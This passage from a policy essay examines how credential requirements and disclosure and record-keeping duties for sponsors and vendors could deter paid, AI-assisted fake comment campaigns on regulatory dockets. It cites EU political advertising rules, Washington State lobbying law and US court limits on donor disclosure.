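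Requiring credentials could add substantially to a campaign's cost. In the earlier example, using a language model to post 10,000 comments from 1,000 accounts cost about $6,040, including $5,000 for advertising and $260 to verify the accounts by text message. If the operator instead had to pay 1,000 real people $10 each for their credentials, the total would rise to about $15,780. Without advertising, it would rise roughly tenfold, from $1,040 to $10,780. Credentials therefore make the most difference where officials or moderators have to read the comments anyway, because a campaign there doesn't need advertising.

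A rich sponsor could still pay real people to comment. At $10 a person, the $4.2 million that the broadband industry spent in 2017 would have bought 420,000 comments, a twentieth of the 8.5 million false ones it got but more than enough to dominate an ordinary docket. Each person would also know about the payment and could tell a reporter.

### Duties for payers and vendors

The other approach is to regulate payment for commenting campaigns. A rule could require anyone who pays for a campaign to disclose it, and require the firms that run it to record who hired them, what they were paid, what text they sent and how each named person agreed to it. The rule would apply whether a model, an employee or a volunteer wrote the comments. A citizen who uses a chatbot to write her own letter would have nothing to report, because she has no client.

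Since October 2025, EU Regulation 2024/900 has required political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. Firms that provide political advertising services must ask clients whether a job is political, and keep records for seven years of the sponsor, the services and the amounts charged. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover. The definition of political advertising covers paid messages spread "by any means" and designed to influence elections, legislation or regulation, so it could plausibly include paid comments on a proposed law. It excludes unpaid personal opinions.

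An early side effect was that Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the regulation took effect, saying that its requirements were unworkable. The regulation therefore drove out large, law-abiding companies but not firms that sell fake accounts, which had never intended to comply. Smaller campaign groups also lost a cheap way to reach voters under their own names.

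A proposal to require firms that stimulate grassroots lobbying to disclose their work failed in the US Senate in 2007, but Washington State has had a disclosure law for grassroots lobbying since the 1970s. Anyone who spends more than a fairly low threshold on a public campaign to influence state legislation must register and report the campaign's organisers, larger contributors and spending. After the net neutrality investigation, New York's attorney general recommended a related duty for people who submit comments on others' behalf.

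Records would help most with tracing, often the hardest step in an investigation. In the deterrence example at the start of this history, the chance of a penalty was 1%, partly because investigators had only a 25% chance of tracing a campaign to its sponsor. If a duty to keep records raised the chance of tracing to 80%, the chance of a penalty would rise to 3.2%, and the fine needed to deter a sponsor who gains $20,000 would fall from $2 million to $625,000. The fine would still be large because records don't help anyone notice the campaign.

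In the dispute over Southern California's heater rules, a duty on vendors would have let the air district ask CiviClick, which delivered the e-mails, for the client's name and for evidence that each sender had approved the message. Vendors can falsify such evidence, as several lead generators did in 2017, but investigators can check it by calling the people it names.

Similar duties could apply to the companies that supply the text. In its abandoned case against Rytr, the FTC tried to ban a review-writing tool altogether. A record-keeping rule would leave the tool available and preserve evidence about a subscriber who generated a thousand reviews. But the companies would have to store everyone's drafts, including private letters and political opinions that users never published. People running a campaign could also avoid the rule by using an open model on their own computers. It seems better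 to place the main duty on firms that deliver comments or supply accounts, since they handle far less private writing and a campaign cannot replace them with a downloaded model.

American courts would look closely at how much disclosure such a law required. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the attorney general. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it had rarely used them for that, and the Court thought collecting them from every charity would discourage people from giving. A rule that covered only paid campaigns above a certain size, and required them to name the client instead of every member or donor, would have a better chance of being upheld. It would also address part of the complaint that defeated the 2007 proposal, since the smallest campaigns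 would have nothing to report.

Front groups would try to exploit a narrow rule. A company could give money to a "citizens' alliance", which would then hire the vendor and appear in the records as the client. One response is Europe's requirement to name whoever ultimately controls the sponsor, but a company can be a group's main funder without formally controlling it.

Vendors in other countries may ignore the law. An agency that receives comments still has some power over these vendors, because it can require anyone who submits in bulk to name the client and describe how the senders gave their consent. It should not discard comments from people who did consent just because their vendor left a form blank, but it could contact a sample of the senders before citing the total as evidence of public opinion.
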